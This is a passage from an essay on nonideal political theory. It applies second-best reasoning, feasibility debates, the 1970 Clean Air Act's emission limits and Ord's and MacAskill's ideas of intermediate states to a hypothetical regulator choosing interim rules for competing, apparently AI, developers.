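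| Arrangement | Developers pausing | Risk from the careful developer | Risk from the careless developer | Total risk | Total if the careless developer is years behind |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both continue | 0 | 3% | 7% | 10% | 4% |
| Both continue under shared inspection | 0 | 2% | 4% | 6% | 3% |
| Only the careful developer pauses | 1 | 1% | 13% | 14% | 2% |
| Both pause | 2 | 1% | 1% | 2% | 2% |

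A paused developer still adds a 1 per cent risk, because customers keep using the versions it has already sold. When only the careful developer pauses, the careless one wins its customers and takes the lead. It then builds more powerful versions with no better testing, so the risk it adds rises from 7 to 13 per cent.

If the regulator measures closeness to the ideal by counting pauses, an arrangement where one developer has stopped is closer than one where neither has, yet it is the worst of the four arrangements. If the careless developer refuses to stop, the best the regulator can do is shared inspection, which involves no pauses.

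The effect of a pause by the careful developer depends on what the careless developer does. If the careless developer has already paused, the careful one's pause lowers the total risk from 4 per cent to 2. If the careless developer continues, the same pause raises the total from 10 per cent to 14. Pausing alone removes two points of the careful developer's own risk, so it helps only if it adds less than two points to the careless developer's risk.

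The last column shows what happens if the careless developer is so far behind that nothing it could build in ten years would be more dangerous than the versions already on the market, with the other assumptions unchanged. It then adds 1 per cent whether or not either developer pauses. A pause by the careful developer alone, previously the worst arrangement, now does as well as a joint pause. The ranking would change back if the lead ran out, so a three-year lead would not justify pausing alone for ten years.

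The regulator's table illustrates the lesson people usually draw from Lipsey and Lancaster, but it isn't strictly an instance of their theorem. The blog post *On Lipsey and Lancaster and Wiens on the theory of second best* points out that their result is about the ratios between quantities that trade off against each other, and doesn't show that people should generally avoid getting close to an ideal. The table needs only the weaker assumption that one company's pause changes what the other does.

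A defender of the target could say that the regulator measured closeness badly. Its ideal was a low risk of disaster, and a 14 per cent risk is further from that than a 10 per cent risk. Goodin conceded that second-best problems arise mostly when people describe an ideal by its surface features (here, the number of companies that have stopped) instead of by the values behind them. Measuring closeness by risk fixes the problem but leaves the target open to the redundancy objection, since the regulator is now only comparing risks.

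Wiens (2019) argues that describing ideals by their values doesn't always escape the problem, because an ideal may be a balance between several values. His model scores a society by multiplying its levels of freedom (f), equality (e) and security (s), subject to the limit f + e²s² = 1. The ideal society has two-thirds of full freedom. If something doubles the ratio of freedom to security from its ideal level, the best society still possible has four-fifths of full freedom, and its ratio of freedom to equality also departs from the ideal. The illustration is weaker than it looks because both ideal ratios reduce to the same equation, f = 2e²s². A society that breaks one therefore can't keep the other, whereas the theorem is about conditions that people could still meet. But regulators do balance values, and one that weighs safety against access to a useful technology can't assume that the balance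 it would want if both developers obeyed is still right when one doesn't.

### Gaus's rugged landscape

The American philosopher Gerald Gaus built a model of reform around such interactions in his 2016 book *The Tyranny of the Ideal*. Each possible set of institutions is a point on a landscape, with similar sets close together, and the height of a point represents how just that society would be. If each institution contributed to justice independently, the landscape would have one peak, which reformers could reach by changing institutions one at a time and keeping every change that helped. But because institutions interact, the same change can help in one society and do harm in another, so the landscape is rugged, with many separate peaks.

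Gaus (2018) argues in *Political Philosophy as the Study of Complex Normative Systems* that reformers on a landscape like this will almost certainly face what he calls the Choice. They can make "relatively certain (perhaps large) local improvements in justice" (quoted in *Introduction to Symposium on Gerald Gaus' The Tyranny of the Ideal*, 2017), or they can pursue the ideal.

The two developers are in this position, with lower risk as higher ground. Suppose the regulator can change only one thing at a time, and the careless developer will pause only if its rival pauses at the same moment. Shared inspection lowers the risk from 10 per cent to 6. If the careful developer then paused alone, its rival would expand even under inspection, and the total risk might rise to 8 per cent. The regulator has reached a local optimum, where any single change increases the risk. The joint pause would lower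 the risk to 2 per cent, but it requires two changes at once.

Defenders of ideals find this alarming because people who only ever go up may stop on a low hill and mistake it for the summit. In the Niskanen Center's *political idealism leads us astray*, a reviewer of the book asks why we should think the mountain we happen to be standing on is a tall one.

Gaus answers that reformers can see very little of the landscape. They can judge arrangements close to their own, because these keep most of the institutions they have experience with. Distant arrangements combine many changes that nobody has seen together. If a society has 20 institutions that can each take two forms, more than a million arrangements are possible, but only 20 differ from the present one in a single institution and 190 in two. A society whose members think alike will imagine few of the possible arrangements, while a diverse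 society will imagine more but disagree about which are better.

Barrett adds that forecasts of social change become less accurate the further ahead they reach, partly because opponents react to each reform and partly because nobody can foresee new technology. The best forecasters can make useful predictions five or even ten years ahead, but much beyond that they do little better than chance.

The regulator can roughly estimate how likely a joint pause must be to succeed before it is worth attempting. Inspection carries a 6 per cent risk. A successful joint pause lowers the risk to 2 per cent, but if the careless developer breaks its word after the careful one has stopped, the risk rises to 14 per cent. If the probability of success is q, the expected risk in per cent is 2q + 14(1 − q), which is below 6 only if q is greater than two-thirds. But the 2 per cent figure is a guess, because nobody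 has tried such a pause. If the risk under a successful pause might equally well be 8 per cent, perhaps because new companies would enter the market, the average is 5 per cent, and the attempt is worthwhile only if q is greater than eight-ninths.

*More On Gaus' The Tyranny of the Ideal* (Holbo, 2016) summarises Gaus's advice as climbing the mountain you are on, because you probably can't see the highest one from there. This is good advice for a regulator with poor information, but the choice between a local improvement and the ideal is often less stark than in the model. The inspectors who bring the risk down to 6 per cent could also tell each developer whether the other had really stopped. That would make a joint pause more likely to hold, so the safe local improvement also leads towards the ideal.

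Some of the starkness comes from the mountain metaphor. Wiens (2017), in a comment on Gaus's book, warns that a metaphor can hide parts of a subject once people let it define the subject. A thermostat is a useful picture of how vaccination rates respond to disease, but someone who saw public health only in that way would forget about budgets and local culture. The landscape metaphor takes the heights as given, though much of the disagreement among reformers is about how to measure them.

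### Wiens's case against guidance by ideals

The theorem of second best, like the rugged landscape, challenges the use of an ideal as a target, but Wiens (2015) thinks the theorem does less damage than its admirers suppose. Many philosophers took it to apply whenever a theorist's background assumptions are false. Rawls assumed that citizens have a sense of justice, for instance, and many actual citizens don't, so on this reading his principles may no longer be worth aiming at. But Lipsey and Lancaster's proof starts from a case where one of the conditions of the ideal itself goes unmet, for whatever reason. A critic who wants to use it against an ideal has to show that some part of the ideal will stay unmet, which is hard to establish without trying to meet it.

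To rule out a joint pause as a target, the regulator therefore needs reason to think that the careless developer will refuse whatever anyone does, and the company's present misconduct is not enough to show that. If the regulator does have such a reason, it can't assume that an unreachable ideal is still worth approaching as closely as possible. It would have to show that trying to get close would turn out better than the alternatives.

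Wiens had already made a more radical argument in *Against Ideal Guidance*, one that doesn't depend on the theorem. Ideal theorists start from basic values such as freedom and equality and derive the principles that would hold in the best society possible under assumed conditions. Reformers want the principles for the best society possible under actual conditions, which may or may not match the assumed ones.

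If the ideal matches the best possible society, it is the right target, but reformers can't know this until they have studied what is actually possible, and that study would identify the best possible society without any help from the ideal. If the two don't match, the ideal might still point the right way, provided the best possible society is also the possible society most like the ideal. Reformers can't know this either until they have found the best possible society and compared it with the ideal, and by then they no longer need the ideal to find it. Wiens concludes that ideals are "utterly uninformative" about which principles to aim at in an unjust world.

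The regulator's table fits this argument well. A joint pause is best if both companies comply, but to find out whether it is the right target, the regulator has to investigate how the careless developer would behave. That is how it gets the figures of 14 and 6 per cent, and it can then choose between the rows without referring to an ideal.

The argument is weaker when nobody can finish the investigation, and Wiens himself is pessimistic about finding the limits of what is feasible. A regulator with a few inspectors might study five arrangements out of a million, and it needs some way to choose those five. An ideal of a world without dangerous releases might lead it to include a joint pause. Critics reply that there are better sources of candidates, such as the causes of past accidents or the rules that other countries have tried. They are probably right about most candidates, but a regulator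 that looked only at existing rules would be unlikely to consider an arrangement that no country has adopted.

### Ruling out dead ends

Barrett agrees with most of the case against targets but thinks many critics of ideals neglect the long run. His main objection to targets is that they change. People revise their idea of the best institutions as they learn, and the best institutions themselves change with technology and climate. Reformers who give up a sure gain today for a distant goal should expect to revise that goal before they reach it, and may find that their sacrifices took them in the wrong direction.

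Barrett thinks reformers should choose policies partly for how much they would learn from them and how easily they could undo them. A safety rule that expires after three years unless the legislature renews it does well on both counts. A related strategy is to aim for an intermediate state from which many good end states can be reached. Barrett compares the reformer to a doctor choosing between two drugs. One has a small chance of curing the patient completely and a large chance of serious side effects, while the other can't cure the patient but will almost certainly help a good deal. The doctor should usually prescribe the second, although this gives up any chance of the ideal result. Barrett gives the ideal only enough weight to settle a near-tie between policies. He also admits that flexibility is risky, since a legislature that can easily improve a rule can also easily weaken it.

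Defenders reply that a target can be useful without being complete or final. Their ideal is a current best guess, which they expect to correct, but it can still rule out dead ends. For example, even a rough idea of a safe industry is enough to see that the ten-year guarantee against further rules in the careless developer's offer would block the way to it.

Barrett could answer that the regulator doesn't need an ideal to see this, because a concern for flexibility already gives it a reason to refuse the guarantee. That seems right for this offer, which gives up nearly every option at once. Other decisions are harder because no regulator can keep every option open. Training a permanent corps of inspectors may use up the money for a shared laboratory. Giving the careful developer a monopoly might end the race but also create a company too powerful to regulate later. The regulator has to decide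 which options are worth preserving, and it can't do that without some view of where they lead.

The regulator can be unsure whether permanent inspection, a joint pause or something nobody has yet proposed would be best. It has to be confident that some of these would be much safer than anything it could still reach after giving them up, and confident enough to accept a few more accidents in the meantime.

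## What makes an interim target achievable

A regulator that wants to keep its options open still needs a rule that developers can meet in the meantime. Suppose it proposes six months of testing for every new version, and the careless developer's managers reply that they can't comply. They could mean that no such test exists, that they would probably fail if they tried, that trying would cost too much, or that they don't want to. The regulator already has reason to help a company that would probably fail and to fine one that refuses to try. It should also drop the requirement if no such test exists, and weigh the expense of testing against the injuries it would prevent.

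### Hard and soft limits

Gilabert and Lawford-Smith, in *Political Feasibility*, proposed two tests for whether people can bring something about. The first is a yes-or-no test, which an outcome fails if producing it would break a hard constraint, such as a law of logic or physics. For example, no strike can win every worker in a country a wage above the country's average. The second is a matter of degree and concerns soft constraints, such as markets, customs and other people's attitudes, which make success less likely without ruling it out. On this account, an outcome is more feasible the more likely a particular agent would be to produce it by trying.

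Gilabert (2017), in *Justice and Feasibility*, distinguishes three stages at which an attempt can fail: deciding to act, acting, and getting the intended result. One worker might find it hard to join a strike, while another might join readily but bargain badly. The careless developer's managers might never decide to test, might abandon a six-month test when a rival launches something new, or might finish it without finding the dangerous defect. A regulator that asks only whether the company's laboratory could run the test would miss the other two stages.

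Some philosophers prefer a single cut-off for feasibility. Geoffrey Brennan and Nicholas Southwood, quoted in the working paper *Feasibility* (2016), define it as "reasonable probability of success conditional upon trying". Gilabert objects that a cut-off hides differences between options on the same side of it. It can also excuse people too easily. If a murderer will spare your son only if you draw the jack of hearts from a shuffled deck, you have one chance in 52, but you still ought to draw a card.

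The regulator might multiply each target's benefit by its chance of compliance. In an invented example, six months of testing would prevent 100 injuries a year if the careless developer complied, but the chance of that is only 15 per cent. The thirty-day notice rule would prevent 20 injuries a year and has a 90 per cent chance of compliance. The notice rule is slightly better because it would prevent an expected 18 injuries a year, compared with 15 for testing.

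The regulator can also raise the chance of compliance. Gilabert argues that people often have "dynamic duties" to make a desirable outcome more achievable later. Workers in several countries, for example, campaigned first for the vote and then used it to win minimum wages and shorter hours. Suppose the regulator spends its whole budget for one year on training inspectors. It prevents no injuries that year, but the chance of compliance with the testing rule rises to 50 per cent. Over five years it can expect to prevent 4 × 50 = 200 injuries, compared with 5 × 18 = 90 under the notice rule.

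Gilabert does not think such sacrifices are always justified. The first step may violate the rights of people who never benefit from the second, or it may turn out to be permanent. Here, people the notice rule would have protected get hurt in the first year, and a new government might cut the inspectors' budget in the second year.

Wiens has objected that money, time and goodwill also have hard limits, so two goals may each be achievable but not both together. Silva (2019), in *The Two-Dimensional Analysis of Feasibility*, replies that we should first ask whether a given agent can reach one goal with the resources it has, and only then which combinations of goals those resources allow. This order is sensible, but a regulator with only a few inspectors will soon face the second question, because it may be able to enforce either of two rules but not both.

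### Whether unwillingness is an excuse

Estlund (2011), in *Human Nature and the Limits (If Any) of Political Philosophy*, accepts for the sake of argument that nobody has a duty to do what they can't do. He denies that people escape a duty because they won't fulfil it, or even because they can't bring themselves to. On his account, a person is able to do something if they would tend to succeed by trying and not giving up. His example is Bill, who dumps his rubbish by the roadside because he is too selfish to take it to the tip. Bill could easily take it there if he tried, and it would be silly of him to plead selfishness as an excuse.

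Bill's plea would be no stronger if everyone were like him. Estlund imagines people queuing behind Bill with the same plea, and each gets the same answer, even if the queue includes the whole human race. Likewise, if fifty developers all rush because they care mainly about profit, their number doesn't excuse any of them.

Estlund leaves open whether phobias and addictions are different. Gilabert replies that these are the only convincing cases in which people can't will something, and that Bill merely finds it hard. Gilabert also doubts that anyone can intentionally do what they can't will to do. The dispute matters less for companies than for people, since shareholders can replace a manager who can't bring himself to wait six months.

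A standard may be right even if people won't meet it, but Estlund thinks a proposal to set up an institution is worthless if it ignores how people will behave. So the regulator can blame the careless developer for testing for less than six months without making six months of testing the rule for next January.

### When a rival would profit

The careful developer is a harder case. It is willing to test for six months but tells the regulator that the rule is infeasible because its rival will ignore the rule and take its customers.

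This complaint combines claims about three outcomes. The first, that the careful company tests for six months, is within its power. The second, that both companies do so, depends on the rival. Silva counts other people's motivation, but not the agent's own, as a soft constraint on what an agent can achieve. The third, that the careful company tests for six months and stays in business, may be improbable.

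Lost sales do not by themselves make testing infeasible. Silva gives the example of a US senator who could vote for a better healthcare system but would probably lose the next election for it. The vote is still entirely feasible, and the likely defeat is a separate consideration. However, financial losses can make testing infeasible over time, because a bankrupt company can't test anything. If the careful developer would lose 5 per cent of its sales, its objection is about cost, not feasibility. If it would close within two years, the regulator can't rely on it to keep testing. The regulator can ask to see the developer's accounts to find out which is true.

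Unlike the careful developer, the regulator can bind both companies, so it can offer to apply the rule to everyone and penalise anyone who breaks it. A company worried only about its rival should welcome this offer, provided it trusts the enforcement. If it still objects, it probably has some other reason. The regulator has less power over a rival abroad, but it can still make compliance a condition of selling in the domestic market.

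### The limits that carmakers called impossible

The US Clean Air Act of 1970 required 1975 model-year cars to emit at least 90 per cent less carbon monoxide and unburned hydrocarbons than 1970 cars, and set a strict limit on nitrogen oxides for 1976. Equitable Growth (2016), a research organisation, describes this as technology-forcing regulation. Congress set limits that no existing technology could meet and let companies choose how to meet them.

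| Grams per mile | Hydrocarbons | Carbon monoxide | Nitrogen oxides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cars without controls | 8.7 | 87 | 3.5 |
| Limits for 1974 | 3.0 | 28 | 3.1 |
| 1970 Act, for 1975 | 0.41 | 3.4 | 3.1 |
| 1970 Act, for 1976 | 0.41 | 3.4 | 0.4 |
| Interim limits for 1975, most states | 1.5 | 15 | 3.1 |
| Interim limits for 1975, California | 0.9 | 9.0 | 2.0 |
| Volvo tested in California, 1976 | 0.20 | 2.8 | 0.17 |

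Lee Iacocca of Ford warned that the 1970 clean air bill "could prevent continued production of automobiles", according to the Cry Wolf Project's *Clean Air Act of 1970*, an advocacy group's collection of such warnings. Carmakers had already made a similar forecast that proved wrong. *Case Study of the Innovation Process* (Dexter, 1979) recounts that in March 1964 they told California they couldn't fit exhaust controls before the 1967 models. In June the state certified four devices as practical and affordable, three of them catalytic converters from outside firms. Under state law, this meant that controls would soon be compulsory. In August the carmakers announced that they could fit controls of their own design to the 1966 models.

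A catalytic converter is a canister in the exhaust pipe that contains metals such as platinum, which help turn pollutants into harmless gases. By 1972 it was the most likely way to meet the new limits, but no company had mass-produced one for cars. The Act allowed the head of the Environmental Protection Agency, William Ruckelshaus, to postpone the limits for one year. He could do so only if the delay was essential to the public interest, the companies had made every effort in good faith, the technology was not available, and the National Academy of Sciences had found no sign that it was. Five companies applied, and he refused them all on 12 May 1972.

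Four vehicle makers went to court after the Environmental Protection Agency refused to delay the 1975 emissions standards for cars. In *International Harvester Co. v. Ruckelshaus* (1973), Judge Leventhal called the car "an essential pillar of the American economy". The court held that wrongly refusing a delay would do more harm than wrongly granting one, and in February it told the agency to reconsider.

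On 11 April 1973 Ruckelshaus granted the one-year delay. In his decision, which opens the U.S. Senate's *Decision of the Administrator of the Environmental Protection Agency* (1973), he found that models making up 66 per cent of sales would almost certainly pass the original limits. But he worried most that the industry would have to make about ten million converters in its first year and might have to halt production. He said he might have discounted this warning if it had come only from carmakers, who gained from delay, but Walker Manufacturing, which made converter parts and stood to lose from a delay, was just as alarmed. He therefore set interim limits strict enough to require converters on new passenger cars in California, about a tenth of the national market, so that every manufacturer would learn to build them.

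An agency needs technical knowledge to weigh claims in this way. Vinsel's *Establishing the State of the Art* describes how the agency assessed the technology and held hearings between 1972 and 1975.

In July 1973 the agency also postponed the nitrogen oxide limit, and in 1974 Congress moved the original 1975 limits to 1977. Early in 1975 Ruckelshaus's successor, Russell Train, added another year because of fears, later shown to be unfounded, that converters gave off dangerous sulfates. That June President Ford asked Congress to keep the existing limits until 1981, according to the White House's *Press Conference of Frank Zarb* (1975). Under a compromise Congress reached in 1977, the hydrocarbon limit set in 1970 took effect in 1980, five years late, and the nitrogen oxide limit for 1981 was 1 gram per mile instead of 0.4.

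Converters arrived on the 1975 models. Dexter reports that General Motors put them on all its cars, Chrysler on 75 per cent and Ford on 70 per cent, and that they added about $110 to the price of a car. A speaker in the Congressional Record for 1975 said the industry had come 83 per cent of the way to the final goal. In June 1976 California tested a Volvo with a newer converter that also controlled nitrogen oxides. The car met every limit in the 1970 Act and used less fuel than Volvo's other models. A year earlier, a General Motors vice president had called that type of converter "a theoretical possibility". Cars are now 99 per cent cleaner than in 1970, according to Resilience's *How California's war on smog* (2026), which attributes much of the improvement to the converter.

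Competition helped the regulator here. The limits covered every car sold in the United States, so a company that ignored them would lose the market to its rivals. Honda developed an engine that met the original 1975 limits without a converter. This weakened Ford and Chrysler's case for delay, especially as both had bought licences to build the engine. General Motors had spent heavily on converters and defended them before Congress. The Swedish carmakers Volvo and Saab were losing American sales because of rising costs at home, and hoped cleaner engines would win customers back. Dexter thinks that without foreign carmakers Congress might well have weakened the limits.

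The carmakers were partly right, since they missed the 1975 date and Congress abandoned the original nitrogen oxide limit for the period covered by the 1977 compromise. But they had a starting point, because their own engineers had tested converters in the 1950s and found them promising. A regulator that set a deadline for the one-in-a-million limit could not count on a similar starting point, since nobody has even a prototype of a test that could establish so small a risk. Developers facing such a deadline would be more likely to produce reassuring paperwork than the breakthrough needed to meet it.

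A target that companies miss can still be useful. *On Being Radical for Non-Ideal Reasons*, the political philosopher Brian Carey's comment on Ronzoni (2018), argues that aiming at something unachievable is sometimes the best way to achieve as much as possible. The 1975 limits had roughly this effect. But each postponement probably encouraged the companies that had invested least to hope for another one.

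### What an inspector can see

Exhaust limits were fairly easy to check because the government prescribed a driving test that any properly equipped laboratory could run. In 1972 the catalyst maker Engelhard announced that a converter had met the 1975 limits for the required 50,000 miles. Ford objected that Engelhard had used special fuel and oil and had not followed the official driving cycle. The companies disagreed about the result, but both knew what a valid test would look like.

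Even a rule that is easy to follow may be out of reach when nobody can detect violations, because of Rawls's assurance problem. The governments that negotiated the Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 dealt with this by limiting the ban to nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water. They left out underground tests, which, as Aditya Sinha explains in a column for The New Indian Express, nobody could reliably detect from a distance. This made the treaty achievable, but the nuclear powers went on testing underground for decades.

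Software is similarly hard to observe. Outsiders can see when a company releases a program, test what the program does, and photograph the company's data centres by satellite. But they can't tell from this what the computers are running, or which unreleased versions the company uses itself. Sinha points out that a data centre training an AI system's successor looks the same from outside as one answering questions about recipes, so a limit on AI self-improvement would be much harder to check than a limit on missiles.

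If the two developers made software, the regulator could follow the example of the test ban and restrict only what they release. The careless developer might then keep its most dangerous version for its own use. This would matter little if most accidents happened to customers, unless an accident inside the company could injure thousands of outsiders. To restrict internal use too, the regulator would need inspectors in the building or records that the company couldn't falsify.

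An achievable interim target is sometimes stricter than the ideal. Ronzoni argues that targets for a flawed world need not be more modest than the ideal. For example, people who want a controlled market economy might reasonably aim for less of a market than they would ideally like if markets can never be kept under control. Likewise, a regulator might ideally let careful companies use a hazardous component. But if inspectors can tell whether a company has the component and can't tell whether it is using it carefully, a complete ban may be the only rule they can enforce.

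### A checklist for interim targets

Rawls's three tests for a nonideal policy are whether it is permissible, politically possible and likely to work. A regulator facing competing developers also needs to test whether anyone can check compliance and whether the rule leaves the goal achievable. The table applies all five tests to the thirty-day notice rule.

| Test | Question | The notice rule |
|---|---|---|
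| Permissible | Does it wrong anyone? | No, if inspectors keep trade secrets confidential |
| Achievable | How likely are developers to comply if they try? | Very likely, since they only send in results they already have |
| Effective | Will it prevent injuries? | Only if the regulator can stop a release |
| Checkable | Can the regulator and the rival detect a breach? | They can detect a late report but not a false one |
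| Leaves the goal open | Does it make the one-in-a-million limit harder to reach? | No, unless developers get a guarantee against later rules in return |

The rule is weakest on the third and fourth tests. The legislature could make it more effective by letting the regulator delay a release when the results are bad, but the careless developer would lobby harder against that power than against paperwork.

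To catch false reports, the regulator could require a working copy of each version along with the results, and repeat the tests on one version in ten, chosen at random. Suppose the careless developer releases twelve versions a year, falsifies every result, and is caught whenever inspectors repeat a test. Inspectors would have about a 72 per cent chance (1 − 0.9¹²) of catching it within the year. If cheating earned it $10 million a year, a fine of more than about $14 million would make cheating unprofitable on average.

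Repeating tests would take inspectors' time, and a regulator with a few inspectors might repeat one test in twenty instead of one in ten. The chance of catching the same developer would then fall to 46 per cent, and the fine would have to exceed about $22 million. But even a small sample would give the regulator accident estimates independent of the companies', and it will need those before it can set a date for the one-in-a-million limit.

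## Aiming for an intermediate state when the best end state is unknown

A regulator that can't tell whether permanent inspection, a joint pause or some untried arrangement would be best can still look for a position from which it could reach any of them. Barrett recommends such intermediate states to reformers in general. The philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill have developed the idea for the future of humanity, where they think a mistake could be permanent.

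### Ord's three phases

In *The Precipice* (2020), Ord argues that humanity has become powerful enough to destroy itself without becoming much wiser. He proposes that people first make humanity safe from existential catastrophe, then take their time deciding what future they want, and only then pursue it.

Ord defines an existential catastrophe as the loss of humanity's long-term potential, through extinction or through a collapse or dystopia that people could never escape. The first phase ends in existential security, "a place where existential risk is low and stays low" (quoted in the forum post *What is existential security*). To reach it, some people must deal with immediate dangers while others change laws and institutions so that later dangers never become as serious.

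Ord shows why the risk of catastrophe has to keep falling. If the risk stayed at 1 per cent per century, humanity would last another hundred centuries on average, about a twentieth of the time it has already existed. If humanity cut the risk by a tenth every century, from 1 per cent to 0.9, then 0.81 and so on, it would have a better than 90 per cent chance of never suffering a catastrophe.

The regulator can do the same calculation by year. If it holds the yearly chance of a disaster at 1 per cent, the chance of at least one disaster within fifty years is about 40 per cent. Halving the yearly chance would still leave a 22 per cent chance over the same period. But if the regulator starts at 1 per cent and cuts the yearly chance by a tenth every year, the total chance of a disaster stays below 10 per cent however long the industry lasts.

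Ord calls the second phase the Long Reflection. People would try to work out which future is best and, if reason could not settle the question, look for the best compromise between the remaining views. He guesses that this would be worth centuries or more, according to the passages in the blog post *Reading List Preview* (2022). *For A Deep Reflection* reports that he later explained he had not meant an exact proposal or a freeze on progress. The economist Robin Hanson's *'Long reflection' is crazy bad idea* (2021) lists other authors' suggestions, which run to millions of years, and calls the idea "spectacularly bad".

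### MacAskill's viatopia

MacAskill generalised the idea in *Viatopia* (2026), an essay for the research organisation Forethought. He thinks that companies racing to build superintelligence, AI far more capable than the best humans in every field, are about to transform society, and that almost nobody has said what should come afterwards. He proposes aiming for viatopia, "an intermediate state of society that is on track for a near-best future". The Long Reflection is one form it could take.

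MacAskill contrasts this with utopianism, which tells people to work out the ideal society and aim for it. He says that every generation has been confident about its ideal and that later generations have found the result repellent.

MacAskill also contrasts aiming for an intermediate state with solving the most urgent problems one at a time, which the philosopher Karl Popper called piecemeal engineering. The writer Kevin Kelly calls a future of small, steady improvements "protopia". MacAskill objects that many huge problems will come at once during the arrival of superintelligence, and people will need some way to rank them, for example when choosing between speeding AI up to cure diseases and slowing it down to gain security and wisdom. But SJ Beard, a researcher on existential risk, suggests in Existential Hope's *Can you build a great future by just being a good person?* that improving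 the world one generation at a time is less likely to backfire than aiming for a final happy state.

The exact definition of viatopia is in a footnote to the copy that MacAskill posted on a forum, *What sort of post-superintelligence society should we aim for?* (2026). A society is a viatopia if its expected value is at least half the value of a guaranteed best feasible outcome. A best feasible outcome is one at the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go from today. In symbols, if a society might have outcome i with probability pᵢ and value vᵢ, and the best feasible outcome has value V, the condition is

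p₁v₁ + p₂v₂ + … ≥ ½V

Suppose V is 100. A cautious society with a 60 per cent chance of an outcome worth 80 and a 40 per cent chance of one worth 20 scores 48 + 8 = 56, so it qualifies. A reckless society that irrevocably commits to one vision, with a 55 per cent chance of the best outcome and a 45 per cent chance of extinction, scores 55 and also qualifies. So a society can satisfy the formula without keeping its options open. MacAskill offers a second definition for people who doubt that values can be added up in this way. It requires a very high probability of a near-best outcome and a very low probability of an astronomically bad one. The reckless society fails this definition because its chance of extinction is too high.

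The case for keeping options open comes instead from MacAskill's provisional list of what a viatopia might contain. He starts from Rawls's primary goods, which rational people want whatever else they want, and looks for the equivalent for whole societies. His candidates include material abundance, scientific knowledge, the ability to avoid war and a very low risk of catastrophe. He also lists conditions that help a society choose its direction, such as a wide range of possible futures, public debate in which better arguments win, and enough stability that nobody can easily overturn the arrangement.

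### Testing the premises

The argument for aiming at an intermediate state has three premises:

1. Nobody knows which end state is best.
2. Some losses are irreversible.
3. Some conditions would help people reach most of the end states that might turn out to be best.

If all three are true, people have good reason to secure those conditions and postpone irreversible choices. The argument also relies on an unstated assumption that people will know more later and act on what they learn.

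The long record of repellent utopias is good evidence for the first premise, but it may also count against viatopia. David Mathers, commenting on MacAskill's essay, asks why people who are bad at describing utopia should be any better at describing viatopia. MacAskill compares society to a teenager who has no career in mind but knows that an education will be useful. But the teenager can look at millions of adults who went to school, while nobody has watched a society live through the arrival of superintelligence. History offers plenty of evidence that avoiding war leaves a society better placed, but much less on how to arrange a debate so that the better arguments win. Wei Dai, another commenter, points out that people disagree about which arguments those are.

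The second premise is plainly true, but the conclusion also requires that little be lost by waiting, as Ord thinks is the case. Distant galaxies move out of reach every year, but *The Precipice* puts the yearly loss at about one part in five billion of humanity's potential. By that measure, lowering the risk of existential catastrophe by a tenth of a percentage point would justify a delay of five million years. But the figure covers only the potential of humanity as a whole. A patient who dies while others reflect on whether to use a new technology loses everything, and just as irreversibly. MacAskill's version would harm such patients less, because he expects that superintelligent systems could make the reflection much shorter.

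Waiting can also close options. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, warn that some windows of opportunity close early. The EA Forum's encyclopedia entry *Long reflection* raises a more damaging objection. Removing nearly all existential risk would probably require large, irreversible decisions about matters such as global government and the settlement of space, and these are the decisions that Ord wanted to leave for the reflection. If that is right, the first two phases can't be kept apart. Stocker, in *Reflecting on the Long Reflection*, also doubts that humanity could sustain the reflection after reaching it.

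These objections do not defeat the more modest rule of taking the steps that are easiest to undo first. MacAskill proposes several such measures in Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better*, including delaying decisions about space and making new global institutions explicitly temporary. He admits that some of his ideas may conflict with reducing existential risk.

People can test the third premise by listing the ends they might want and what each would require. Nearly everyone's ideal requires a low risk of catastrophe. Abundance matters less to someone whose ideal is a frugal religious community. *Reading List Preview* also warns that treating reflection as the way to find good values can exclude the values of people who reflect less.

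Suppose the regulator is considering three end states for its industry: inspected competition, a joint pause, and a single publicly owned developer. Trained inspectors would help with all three. A shared testing laboratory would help with inspected competition and public ownership but might work against a pause, because companies that can test faster can also release faster. Long licences that companies can sell would suit competition but make public ownership much more expensive. The regulator should therefore train inspectors first, think harder about the laboratory, and keep any licences short.

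### Who controls the waiting period

Keeping options open requires someone to stop other people from closing them. In Ord's case, that might take an authority that could, for centuries, prevent any government or company from making an irreversible move, and its rulers might never give up that power. Mathers noticed that MacAskill's list of conditions does not mention concentrated power. MacAskill does address it in *How to Make the Future Better*, where preventing autocracy comes first among the ways to keep options open.

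The difficulty remains because MacAskill also wants a viatopia to be hard to overturn. Measures that protect it from a coup also protect its rulers from reformers. A constitution that only a large majority can amend partly solves this, but only while someone other than the rulers counts the votes.

The regulator has the same problem on a smaller scale. If the legislature gives it emergency power to stop releases, its officials may find reasons to keep that power after the emergency. With an expiry date, they have to justify the power again, but the careless developer also knows exactly when to lobby.

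### Berg's incomplete ideal

People who disagree about the best society often agree about parts of it. *Incomplete Ideal Theory* (Berg 2019) bases a method on this partial agreement. Berg agrees with Simmons that reformers need a goal, and with Sen that they won't agree on a complete one. She borrows a solution from the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, who observed that judges can agree on a result without agreeing on the theory behind it. Similarly, people can agree to protect endangered species while disagreeing about whether to do so for the sake of humans, the animals or the whole environment.

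Berg's reformers first list concrete features of a good society that most people accept. They then use evidence to check whether the features fit together and revise the list as they learn. Berg cites American polls in which 88 per cent of Republicans and 78 per cent of Democrats supported Medicare, public health insurance for older people. She also notes that many parts of President Obama's health care law were more popular than the law itself, which suggests that some of the opposition was to the party behind it.

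Her features belong to the end state, while MacAskill's are means of reaching an end that nobody can yet describe. But her ideal is provisional too. She says Americans in the 1990s probably could not have agreed on same-sex marriage but might have agreed on civil unions, which would have been the wrong ideal but still a useful step towards the right one.

The regulator could apply her method at a public hearing. Insurers, customers and the neighbours of a plant might all want compensation for accident victims and independent testing of every version, though for different reasons. The regulator would then ask how the two features interact. If each company has to pay its own victims, it has a motive to hide early accidents from the testers, so a common fund might be better.

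Berg admits that an incomplete ideal will have gaps, may be wrong, and may favour existing arrangements because it starts from what people already accept. She claims, less cautiously, that it protects reformers from the problem of the second best because they will know how the parts of the ideal interact. The coconut monopoly is a counterexample, because knowing how prices fit together in the ideal economy would not tell the government whether to tax bananas. Berg does call for empirical research, which would provide most of the protection she attributes to the ideal.

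### Whether ideal visions of AI governance are dangerous

In a 2018 research agenda, the political scientist Allan Dafoe identified "AI ideal governance", the study of what institutions for AI should eventually look like, as a distinct field. Critics fear that designing ideal institutions imposes one way of life on everyone. Defenders reply that a plan for institutions can leave private lives alone. Robert Nozick, for example, imagined a framework in which communities pursue different utopias and anyone may leave their community. This is a good reply where people can leave, but moving to another community would not protect anyone from an AI accident that affects the whole world.

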